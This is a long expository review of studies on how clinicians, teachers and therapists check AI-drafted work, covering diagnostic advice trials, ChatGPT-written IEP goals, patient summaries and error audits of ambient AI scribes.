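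Several features of the trial may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. The researchers selected cases for their difficulty, and the physicians working without AI could not look anything up. One author works at Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore describe the study as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday benefit.

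Physicians gained most from AI advice in the hardest quarter of cases, where those who could see it did 44 points better than those who couldn't. In the easiest quarter they did about 8 points worse, perhaps because suggestions distract physicians who already know the answer. But a case counted as easy if unaided physicians got it right. Cases they got right by luck would therefore count as easy and make the AI look harmful, while cases they got wrong by bad luck would count as hard and make it look helpful. Luck probably explains part of both differences.

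### When advice corrects more decisions than it spoils

Several experiments have recorded the same practitioners' decisions with and without AI, so researchers can count how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists in a randomized trial diagnosed lung tissue with an AI system built for that purpose. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, and the researchers counted how often AI advice moved an estimate across the 25% mark. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, primary care physicians wrote plans for patients and revised them after reading an AI recommendation.

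| Study | Decisions made with AI | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 5,264 | 477 | 32 |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues | 200 | 51 | 6 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 560 | 29 | 38 |

In the lung study, AI improved about 15 decisions for every one it made worse. In the tumor cell study, it made slightly more decisions worse than it improved. The lung pathologists' AI system had few opportunities to mislead them, because it displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%). The difference between the studies therefore doesn't show that the lung pathologists were much better at resisting bad advice. For the same reason, a hospital can't use such counts to measure how vigilant its reviewers are.

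*Stuck on Suggestions* also varied the time available, unlike the tests of error detection in the previous section. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates ended up further from the truth. The sample was too small for a formal statistical test, so this finding is only descriptive.

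The most encouraging evidence on how physicians filter advice comes from a November 2026 study by Bergamaschi and colleagues. Nine primary care physicians worked through 200 written scenarios, with one physician per scenario. They first wrote a plan covering possible diagnoses, tests and treatment, using standard references if they wished. They could then revise it after reading a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that had searched the web and combined four of its own drafts. The share of plans that followed recommended practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0%.

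Physicians seldom made harmful changes. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios, dropped a necessary test in 3.5%, and dropped a necessary treatment, referral or follow-up in 0.5%. One physician rejected the AI's suggestion to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis, but physicians accepted many of its suggestions for extra tests and safety checks. They relied on the AI most in specialist cases, which they knew least about, leaving their plan unchanged in only 7.5% of them, compared with 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases. The share of good plans in specialist cases doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Five of the six plans that got worse were for ordinary clinic cases. This is a very small number, but the pattern resembles the one in Madrid, where AI helped least on easy cases.

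The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the study shows how physicians handle generally good advice but reveals little about how they would handle bad advice. An LLM graded the plans. Its grades matched physicians' grades on 89% of the AI-written plans used to calibrate it, but those plans contained only one error that physicians rated as major, so the grader's ability to recognize dangerous advice remains uncertain. The grading also rewarded thoroughness, so a busy physician who leaves out a low-value test loses marks, while an LLM can easily list every test in the textbook. As in the dermatology study, no group took a second look without AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research.

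### Good advice that physicians do not use

Physicians can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example, a trial in late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

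*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can make a radiologist too confident when the two agree.

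This result seems to contradict Dratsch's, in which radiologists readily followed wrong suggestions, but those radiologists had just seen the system get ten images right in a row. The same person can also follow AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The dermatologists, for example, accepted most wrong answers that seemed to have a supporting citation and rejected most right answers that did not.

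Later trials of LLMs have been more favorable than the one by Goh and colleagues. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care in a further trial by Goh's group, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but bases this on Goh's 2024 trial, which Sánchez treats as the only randomized one. Everett's results are a reason to revise that conclusion.

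Better decisions on written cases do not guarantee better health for patients. In a large trial in working primary care clinics, cited by Bergamaschi and colleagues, an AI system improved documentation and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

The strongest evidence of benefit for patients comes from the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but chance could explain that difference. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never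 have caused harm.

The Swedish totals already include any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI was wrong, and screening with AI still did better. This is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment measured how badly radiologists do when the AI is wrong, because the Swedish result also depends on how often that happens. A hospital that installs a less accurate system, or uses the same one on patients whose scans it reads less accurately, can't count on the Swedish result, and its radiologists may be no better at noticing the AI's errors than Dratsch's were.

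## Expert ratings of AI-written goals, profiles and teaching materials

Unlike a mammogram, a goal or a profile seldom has a single right answer, so researchers usually ask experts to rate the text. Ratings of an unedited AI draft give some idea of how much a reviewer will have to fix. Ratings of text that a practitioner wrote with AI's help show how good the finished work is, but not what share of the AI's errors the practitioner caught.

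### A trial of ChatGPT for IEP goals

In *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024), Rakap and Balikci randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to write IEP goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups received written guidelines on SMART goals, and the ChatGPT group also received a handout on how to use the tool. According to GovTech, the goals written by the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and those written by the other 15 scored between 5.5 and 9.2.

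Teachers with ChatGPT also wrote a larger share of goals about communication, social skills, movement, sensory skills and self-care, while those without it wrote more about behavior and early academic skills. ChatGPT may have reminded teachers of needs they would have overlooked, or steered them toward goals that are typical for autism in general. The quality scores don't show which happened, because they depend mainly on how a goal is written, not on whether it was the right one to choose.

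### How a goal can score ten out of ten and still be wrong

The usual instrument for rating these goals is the Revised IEP/IFSP Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument (R-GORI), which dates from 1995. (An IFSP is a similar plan for infants and toddlers.) It has ten items in four groups, and a goal earns one point for each item it meets. Suppose an LLM works from the faulty profile of Nora, which leaves out her hearing loss and blames her missed instructions on poor attention. It writes this goal:

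> By May, when an adult or classmate gives her a two-step spoken instruction during everyday activities, Nora will complete both steps without a reminder in four out of five attempts.

| Group | What the rater considers | Nora's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the skill help the child take part in daily life? | Yes, teachers give instructions all day |
| | Would someone else have to step in if the child lacked the skill? | Yes, an adult would have to repeat each step |
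| Generality | Is it a broad skill, not a single narrow task? | Yes, it covers any two-step instruction |
| | Could a teacher adapt it for children with different disabilities? | Yes, for example by using pictures |
| | Can the child use it with different people, places and materials? | Yes, in class, in the gym and at home |
| Instructional context | Can adults teach it in the way the child will use it? | Yes, during ordinary lessons |
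| | Can a teacher or parent easily prompt it? | Yes, by giving an instruction |
| Measurability | Can an observer see or hear it? | Yes |
| | Can an observer count or time it? | Yes, by counting completed instructions |
| | Does the goal allow a clear standard for success? | Yes, four out of five |

The goal gets all ten points, but it is wrong for Nora. She misses instructions because she can't hear them from the back of the room, and practicing paying attention won't change that. She needs a seat near the front with her right ear toward the teacher, and perhaps a goal about telling the teacher when she has missed something. Under the LLM's goal, her teacher would record a failure of attention every time Nora didn't hear an instruction.

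A rater who had only the faulty profile would have no reason to object. A rater with Nora's whole file would learn about the hearing loss, but R-GORI has no item for whether a goal addresses the real cause of a problem. The file may also omit things her teacher knows, such as that Nora takes her hearing aid out in the noisy cafeteria and often forgets to put it back. Leo's reading goal would also score well despite its invented baseline.

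High R-GORI scores still have some value, because vague, unmeasurable goals are a common fault in IEPs and ChatGPT seems to help teachers avoid them. But a school that used the scores to decide how carefully to check AI-assisted goals would check goals like Nora's least carefully.

### Novice teachers, experienced teachers and real pupils

Rakap also found that teachers wrote better goals with AI. In *Chatting With GPT*, 22 novice special education teachers wrote goals for five children with autism, and Rakap randomly assigned some of them to use ChatGPT. Those teachers finished significantly faster than the others, and their goals scored significantly higher on R-GORI, whether or not they had earlier training in writing goals. Their goals also covered more of the children's particular strengths and needs.

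A doctoral study at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, completed in 2026, had similar results but a weaker design. Its 44 participants, mostly trainee teachers, wrote goals, received training and then wrote goals with ChatGPT. Their R-GORI scores rose and they worked faster. The study had no group that trained without ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from the training or from practice. The timing was also inconsistent because the first test took place online. The study didn't record what participants changed in ChatGPT's drafts, so it is unclear whether they reviewed the drafts or copied them.

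Experienced teachers may gain less from using ChatGPT. In the 2025 study by Waterfield and colleagues, 56 special educators from 22 states wrote goals from a pupil's profile, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. According to Edutopia, the researchers compared the two sets on six qualities, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and found no statistically significant difference. Blad reports that experienced special educators rated the goals, whereas Edutopia attributes the analysis to the research team. Most participants thought ChatGPT's goals were as good as a special education teacher's or better.

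The results may differ because experienced teachers already write measurable goals, which leaves ChatGPT less to improve. The order of the tasks may also have helped ChatGPT, because each teacher had thought the case through before writing a prompt. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the goals were equally good, since a study of this size can miss a small gap.

*Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT*, a study of six teachers in Greece, is the only one of these studies known to have involved lessons with real pupils. The teachers planned and taught lessons for pupils with learning disabilities, three with ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, and three without. The teachers with ChatGPT had an average overall quality score of 52.67, against 16.80 for the others. These scores are probably totals that rise with every extra goal, because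 some of them vary more than averages on a ten-point scale could. The teachers with ChatGPT wrote 271 goals and the others wrote 97. Dividing the scores by the number of goals shrinks the advantage from threefold to about 12%, which means little with three teachers in each group.

The teachers' comments are more useful than the scores. One found ChatGPT's long-term goals fine but its short-term goals too general, and said she would have added more detail by hand, especially for two lessons on particular speech sounds. Another thought the suggested methods were appropriate but seemed designed for ideal conditions, whereas anything can happen in a real classroom. The teachers could see these problems of fit because they knew the pupils and had to teach the lessons.

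Evidence on whether AI saves time is also mixed. Rakap's novices saved time, and Casey Celeste, a teacher interviewed by Edutopia, says a solid IEP used to take her four to six hours and AI has cut that by more than half. But two of the three Greek teachers who used ChatGPT spent longer preparing than usual, apparently because they were still learning to use it.

### How much of a draft experts change

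Scores for finished goals do not separate the AI's work from the teacher's. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, recorded how experts edited an AI's drafts. GPT-5.5 filled in the fields of an IEP form from 25 parent-teacher conversations that another model had generated. Two special education experts then kept, corrected, deleted or rewrote each field. They left 64% of the fields unchanged.

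Neither figure is an error rate. Changing a single word for style counted as a correction, and an expert might have left a field unchanged either because they checked it and found it sound or because they overlooked a mistake. Chen and Ou could have distinguished these two cases by planting a few errors in the drafts.

The experts spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each case. Chen and Ou describe this as a 90.5% time saving compared with 30 minutes to fill in the form from scratch, but the 30 minutes is an estimate they did not test. The experts also had a head start over a teacher opening a new file, because they had already read the conversations in order to rate them.

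### Summaries of patients' records

A profile should be easier to judge than a goal, because a rater can compare most of it with the record. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven English family doctors invent 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. For each record, GPT-4 and one of the other doctors each wrote a summary of about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three more of the doctors then rated both summaries with the full record in front of them.

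The doctors' summaries received a slightly higher average rating, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, although GPT-4's summary did better for 25 of the 70 records. Raters' main complaint about GPT-4 was padding. They agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of their ratings of doctors' summaries, but in only 40.5% of their ratings of GPT-4's. They also thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important, which is probably related, since a summary that includes more usually omits less. The results show that human authors leave things out too, so an AI draft with gaps is not necessarily worse than what it replaces.

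The doctors took a median of seven minutes just to read each record, while GPT-4 produced its summary in 16 seconds. A doctor with ten-minute appointments could rarely spend seven minutes reading, so summaries that doctors write in practice may be worse than those in the study. The lack of time would also make it hard to check GPT-4's summary against the record.

The raters reported 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. The doctor had increased it because the patient was tolerating the lower dose, and had not yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. Like the error in Nora's profile, this one gave a false explanation for a true fact. The counts include only the inaccuracies that raters noticed. Clinicians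 often miss a third or more of the errors planted in tests, so the true numbers could be considerably higher for both GPT-4 and the doctors.

Shemtob and colleagues did not tell the raters who had written each summary, but the raters guessed correctly 89.8% of the time. Any who expected doctors to write better summaries may have marked GPT-4 down, and the difference of 0.39 points is small enough for this to explain it. The raters were also all co-authors of the study, so they had a stake in the result. The ratings are good evidence that the two kinds of summary were similar in quality, but they don't reliably show which was better.

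### Therapy plans and replies to patients

Speech therapists have rated a wider range of AI-written work. Birol, Berber Çiftci and colleagues (2025), in *Is there any room for ChatGPT AI bot in speech-language pathology?*, gave GPT-4 invented cases covering seven types of disorder, including stuttering and swallowing problems. The model wrote reports, treatment plans, practice exercises and other materials. Fifteen practicing therapists in Turkey then rated the accuracy, completeness and relevance of each response as low, medium or high.

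Most ratings were high, but GPT-4 did much worse on some tasks than others. For children who mispronounce speech sounds, 12 of the 15 therapists rated the accuracy of its report as high, eight rated its treatment plan as high, and none rated its practice exercises as high. When asked for Turkish words that differ only in "p" and "b", GPT-4 paired "pati" (paw) with "bati", which is not a Turkish word. It also made up words beginning with "ğ", which never starts a Turkish word.

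A Turkish therapist would notice these mistakes immediately. An unsuitable treatment plan is harder to recognize, and the therapists had no actual client to compare the plans with. Ratings of treatment plans elsewhere are less favorable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues in which AI-written speech therapy plans were rated from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations". For the vignettes paper itself, Yilan Liu used LLMs to write fictional school cases with IEP goals. Only software has scored these cases, and Liu wants experts to review them before anyone uses them for teaching.

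Experts can also look for problems that general rating scales leave out. In *AI for Responsive Speech Language Pathology*, 13 speech therapists evaluated AI-generated materials for disabled children from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. The researchers also assessed them for cultural, linguistic and disability bias. R-GORI has no item for bias, so a conversation goal built around a holiday the child's family does not celebrate could still earn full marks.

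*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI replies to patients in an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy, a psychotherapy that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The patients were fictitious and had lasting physical symptoms that no other condition explained. Experienced therapists replied to five of their messages, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers took the model's first reply to each message, unedited, and showed all ten replies to 54 doctors and psychologists without revealing who had written them.

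Raters gave the AI's replies an average of 4.00 for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and the therapists' replies 3.96. The AI scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). In their written comments, raters described the AI's replies as polished but generic, at times too empathetic and not challenging enough. Not challenging patients enough is a weakness in a therapy that often requires them to do things they would rather avoid, and the average scores barely reflect it.

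These raters were less certain than Shemtob's about who had written what. They correctly identified 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the AI's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This makes it harder to attribute the similar scores to prejudice for or against AI. But with only five patient messages, one unusually good or bad reply could have shifted the averages.

Lamm and colleagues envision a system in which therapists edit AI drafts before sending them, but their experiment did not test the editing. The therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, so a draft of equal quality could save a lot of time if therapists can make a generic reply specific to the patient in much less than 18 minutes. Sánchez argues that researchers should measure how clinicians perform with AI rather than infer the benefit from the model's accuracy, and the same reasoning applies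 to inferring it from ratings of the model's drafts.

### Teaching materials

Readers of teaching materials are still learning the subject and may not know enough to doubt errors. Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Expert assessment of ChatGPT’s ability to generate illness scripts*, tested GPT-4 on material for medical students. An illness script is a short structured summary of a disease, including its causes, usual course, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. GPT-4 wrote scripts for 184 diseases, and three physicians each scored every script from 1 to 5.

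| Total from the three physicians | Meaning | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Sufficient for medical students | 103 (56.0%) |
| 14 | Partly deficient but acceptable | 52 (28.3%) |
| 13 or less | Inadequate in several respects | 29 (15.8%) |

The cutoffs are strict. A script counted as sufficient only if all three physicians gave it full marks, and losing two points was enough to put it in the lowest group. Many of the faults were vague statements, such as "heart murmur" without the specific kind, probably partly because the prompt limited each entry to fewer than 50 characters.

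Other faults could have done harm. GPT-4 recommended breathing into a paper bag for hyperventilation, which doctors no longer advise, and suggested inappropriate antibiotics for one type of breast inflammation. The physicians judged six of the 14 scripts on heart and circulatory diseases inadequate, and five of the 11 on psychiatric conditions, but none of the 13 on skin diseases. A lecturer who checked only a few skin disease scripts would therefore have found none of the inadequate ones.

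*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven LLMs replied to the same student math errors. Expert tutors received higher ratings than novices, and the larger LLMs came close to the experts on average. The LLMs' replies were longer and more polite but made less use of the conversational techniques typical of expert tutors. Replies that pressed the student for accuracy and reasoning tended to get higher ratings, and very polite replies tended to get lower ones. The therapists and the expert tutors seem to have shared a strength, in that their replies asked more of the person they were helping.

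Results for one tool may not apply to another. In *Learning in Context* (2025), five experts ranked lessons that several AI systems had tailored to students' backgrounds and interests. Two experts ranked each lesson, without knowing which system had produced it. The underlying model affected how engaging and natural the experts found the lessons, and how well they thought the lessons suited the student. A school that chose a tool for its good ratings would therefore need new ratings if the supplier changed the model.

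Practitioners have already replaced many of the models in these studies. Birol and Yanagita both used GPT-4 in July 2023, and Shemtob used it a few months later. A current model would probably invent fewer Turkish words, recommend fewer outdated treatments and produce a smaller share of inadequate illness scripts.

### Whether raters agree, and whether they are right

If two experts give the same text very different scores, their average is a poor measure of its quality. The two experts in Chen and Ou's study rated 80 of the invented conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. One gave a top score to 72 of them and the other to 52. Their kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

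A simple count of matching scores would have hidden the problem, because both experts gave so many fives that they would have matched on about 62% of the conversations even if they had assigned their scores at random. Chen and Ou attribute the low kappa to one expert being more lenient. That explains part of it, but kappa could still have reached about 0.3 if both experts had rated the same conversations lower.

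The speech therapists in Turkey appear to have agreed much better, with a reliability of 0.755 out of 1, which Birol and colleagues call good, but this figure is for the average of all 15 therapists' ratings. The standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives about 0.17. A panel of 15 can judge a set of drafts fairly consistently, but a clinic normally has one therapist check each draft, and another might well judge it differently.

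Family doctors also rated the same summary differently. Two ratings of the same summary were 2.04 points apart on average when a doctor had written it and 1.38 points apart when GPT-4 had. Both gaps are several times larger than the 0.39-point difference between the average scores for doctors' and GPT-4's summaries. Some of this variation is a matter of taste, since one doctor may want a full history and another only the current problems. Researchers can average out such differences by using many raters, but that doesn't make a summary suit the particular doctor who has to use it.

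Raters can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. Researchers would have to follow pupils to find out whether highly rated goals are better for them, and none of these studies did so systematically. The Greek teachers using ChatGPT were mostly satisfied with their pupils' progress but wanted later assessments to confirm that the pupils had mastered the skills.

*Edustories* (2026) shows how researchers could test experts' judgment against results. It is a collection of real classroom cases, each describing a pupil's background, the teacher's response to a problem and the outcome. For 310 samples, the researchers compared the outcomes with experts' opinions of whether the teacher's response was appropriate. The experts' labels agreed in 82.6% of cases (kappa 0.74), so experts can agree well on some educational questions. The responses in these cases came from teachers, not from AI. To test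 AI-written goals the same way, researchers could collect expert ratings in September and compare them with pupils' progress in May. They would need many pupils, because progress depends on much more than the wording of a goal.

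## What happens to AI drafts in everyday use

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe in their own clinics to produce 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues had them rate 356 of the drafts for errors. Unlike most expert raters, these physicians had seen the patients and had to sign the notes.

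They found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misreported something from the visit or credited it to the wrong person. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They also graded each error by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error in the top two grades, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially dangerous error.

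The true rate could be higher. The physicians checked the drafts against their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and a draft counted as sound if they overlooked its errors. In tests with planted errors, clinicians often miss a third or more of them. The participants were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. But some of the omissions may have been matters of taste, because the survey counted anything missing that the physician would have included.

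### Audits that compare notes with recordings

An auditor with a recording can find errors that a physician has forgotten or never noticed. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight consultations to seven commercial scribes. Clinics use these products, but actors performed the consultations, so the results don't show how clinics use them.

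Every product made errors, and 83.8% of the errors were omissions. Hallucinations were more than three times as likely as omissions to be serious (18.8% against 5.3%), but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. Asgari and colleagues had found much the same pattern in GPT-4's notes.

Some consultations were harder to summarize than others. The median number of errors was zero for a consultation about headaches, in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and five for one about a rash, in which the diagnosis was uncertain. After a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven products added a diagnosis that the doctor had not made, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. A doctor could easily accept such a plausible addition. Notes from visits that end without a clear diagnosis may therefore need the most careful checking.

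In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or simulated consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI output needs evaluation. They used none of the company's products in the audit and published their full method.

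An LLM checked every note 12 times. In 11 passes it looked for one particular kind of error, and in the other it looked for errors of any kind. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived represented roughly 265 distinct errors, because several passes often found the same one. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. A physician on the research team checked 21 of the findings and upheld 20, and an outside clinician checked 12 and upheld them all.

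The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One scribe recorded a paracetamol dose of one 500 mg tablet where the doctor had allowed two. The same scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A hospital that trusted this note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Some notes listed planned tests as already done. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, and two products recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

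The second-largest group was invented identities. When one patient's name was inaudible, an AI scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Many hospitals connect their scribes to the patient's record, which would provide the right name. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### How the count depends on the counter

In an August 2026 study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Henry Bergman and colleagues, who published the study, all have ties to the vendor whose scribe they evaluated. The clinicians may have missed most of the faulty notes, the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms, or both. Asking more clinicians might not settle the question. In another study by Bergman's group,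 ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fox and colleagues used 115 of their own notes to measure the effect of the counting method. They kept the notes and the list of possible errors the same and changed only the reviewing model or its instructions.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
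|---|---|---|
| Model A | Reject a possible error if there is any defensible reason to | 27.8% |
| Model B | The same | 54.8% |
| Model A | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

None of these is the true rate. The two clinicians who checked the findings seem to have been closer to the lenient standard, because they also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and considered all 13 genuine. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

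The standard also affects which errors look most common. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed findings, far below the 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people. The models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, which they could check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, which took more judgment because they had to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. Sometimes they rejected an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a doctor reading the relevant section would have missed it.

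NHS England's guidance, updated in July 2026, requires hospitals to obtain a supplier's error rate before they adopt an AI scribe, but gives no standard method for calculating it. A supplier could therefore honestly report very different rates for the same product. In the same month, Britain's medicines regulator published guidance that a scribe is not a medical device if it summarizes consultations for a clinician to review. NHS England had considered such tools likely to be medical devices in 2025. The new classification depends on the clinician's review, but neither Draper nor Fox measured how many errors clinicians catch before signing.

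An error rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since doctors' own notes contain errors. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardized visits. Raters who did not know the source scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports higher overall scores for AI notes in an outpatient clinic, where they averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized, though slightly less accurate.

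The difference may be due to working conditions, since the outpatient clinicians wrote their notes during their ordinary work, while those in the veterans' study wrote from a recording. The outpatient comparison also covered only 18 pairs of notes, and both studies used versions of a rating scale that can be unreliable. When two raters used it on 220 emergency department notes, their scores had almost no correlation (0.07).

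### What clinicians change in a draft

The vendor in the Davis pilot supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes as the scribe had written them. Editing varied widely among physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, had edited. Of the 713 edits they analyzed, 40.0% involved tests or procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits in more than one category.

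| What clinicians did | Example | Was the draft wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised facts and details | Changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit | Probably |
| Added detail that their specialty needs | Added measurements for individual fingers to a hand surgery note | Not necessarily, though it may have been incomplete |
| Changed how certain a statement was | Changed "due to" to "likely due to" | Only if the draft was more certain than the evidence allowed |
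| Replaced conversational wording | Changed "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition" | No |
| Reorganized or shortened the text | Turned a long paragraph into a bullet list | Usually not |

The answers in the last column are inferences, because Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. An edit that looks like a correction could be a mistake, for instance if a doctor misremembered a dose.

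### Why editing is a poor measure of errors

Clinicians have many reasons to change a draft that contains no errors. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the Irvine group interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, but 25 talked about billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 about making notes more professional or quicker to read. These numbers don't show how often each reason leads to an edit, because the researchers asked the clinicians to explain example edits.

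Doctors may need to edit a draft even when it reports the conversation accurately. Some edits protect the doctor. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Other edits satisfy an insurer. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation.

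The interviews also revealed serious errors. In one case, an AI scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included the discussion in the note. If a hospital counted edits, correcting either error might count as a smaller change than turning a paragraph into bullet points.

The Davis figures suggest that physicians often edit notes without finding an error. Physicians edited about 85% of the notes in the vendor's data but had concerns about only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least half of all notes without finding an error.

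An unedited draft is just as hard to interpret, because the physician may have checked every line and found nothing wrong, or signed it without reading it. In the older study of dictated notes, some physicians signed notes that still had conspicuous blanks. A heavily edited note can also still contain an error, because a doctor rearranging paragraphs may overlook a wrong dose.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or leave unedited, because a change could indicate that physicians have become less vigilant. But a rise in unedited notes could also mean the supplier has improved the scribe. To find out which, a hospital would have to compare a sample of the unedited notes with recordings or transcripts, which it may no longer have if its scribe deletes them automatically.

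Editing also uses up some of the time a scribe saves. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Still, in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that they spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit in a first evaluation at their own clinic.

### The errors that clinicians notice

The cardiologists also list errors they caught. Their Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". A cardiologist is unlikely to sign a note with either error. More dangerously, the scribe added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a draft after a patient had talked about cancer. If this had stayed in the signed record, another doctor could have mistaken it for a real recommendation.

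Such accounts are a poor guide to the errors that get through, because clinicians can only describe the ones they notice. The same bias would affect incident reports from schools. If another child's name appeared in Leo's plan, his parents would spot it at once, but they would have no reason to question a false baseline.

These studies also don't show how often an error in a draft harms a patient. Taylor's physicians graded the harm an error could do if it stayed in the note, and Guo's analysis of edits did not follow what happened to patients. To measure harm, researchers would have to find the errors that remained in signed notes and check whether anyone had acted on them.

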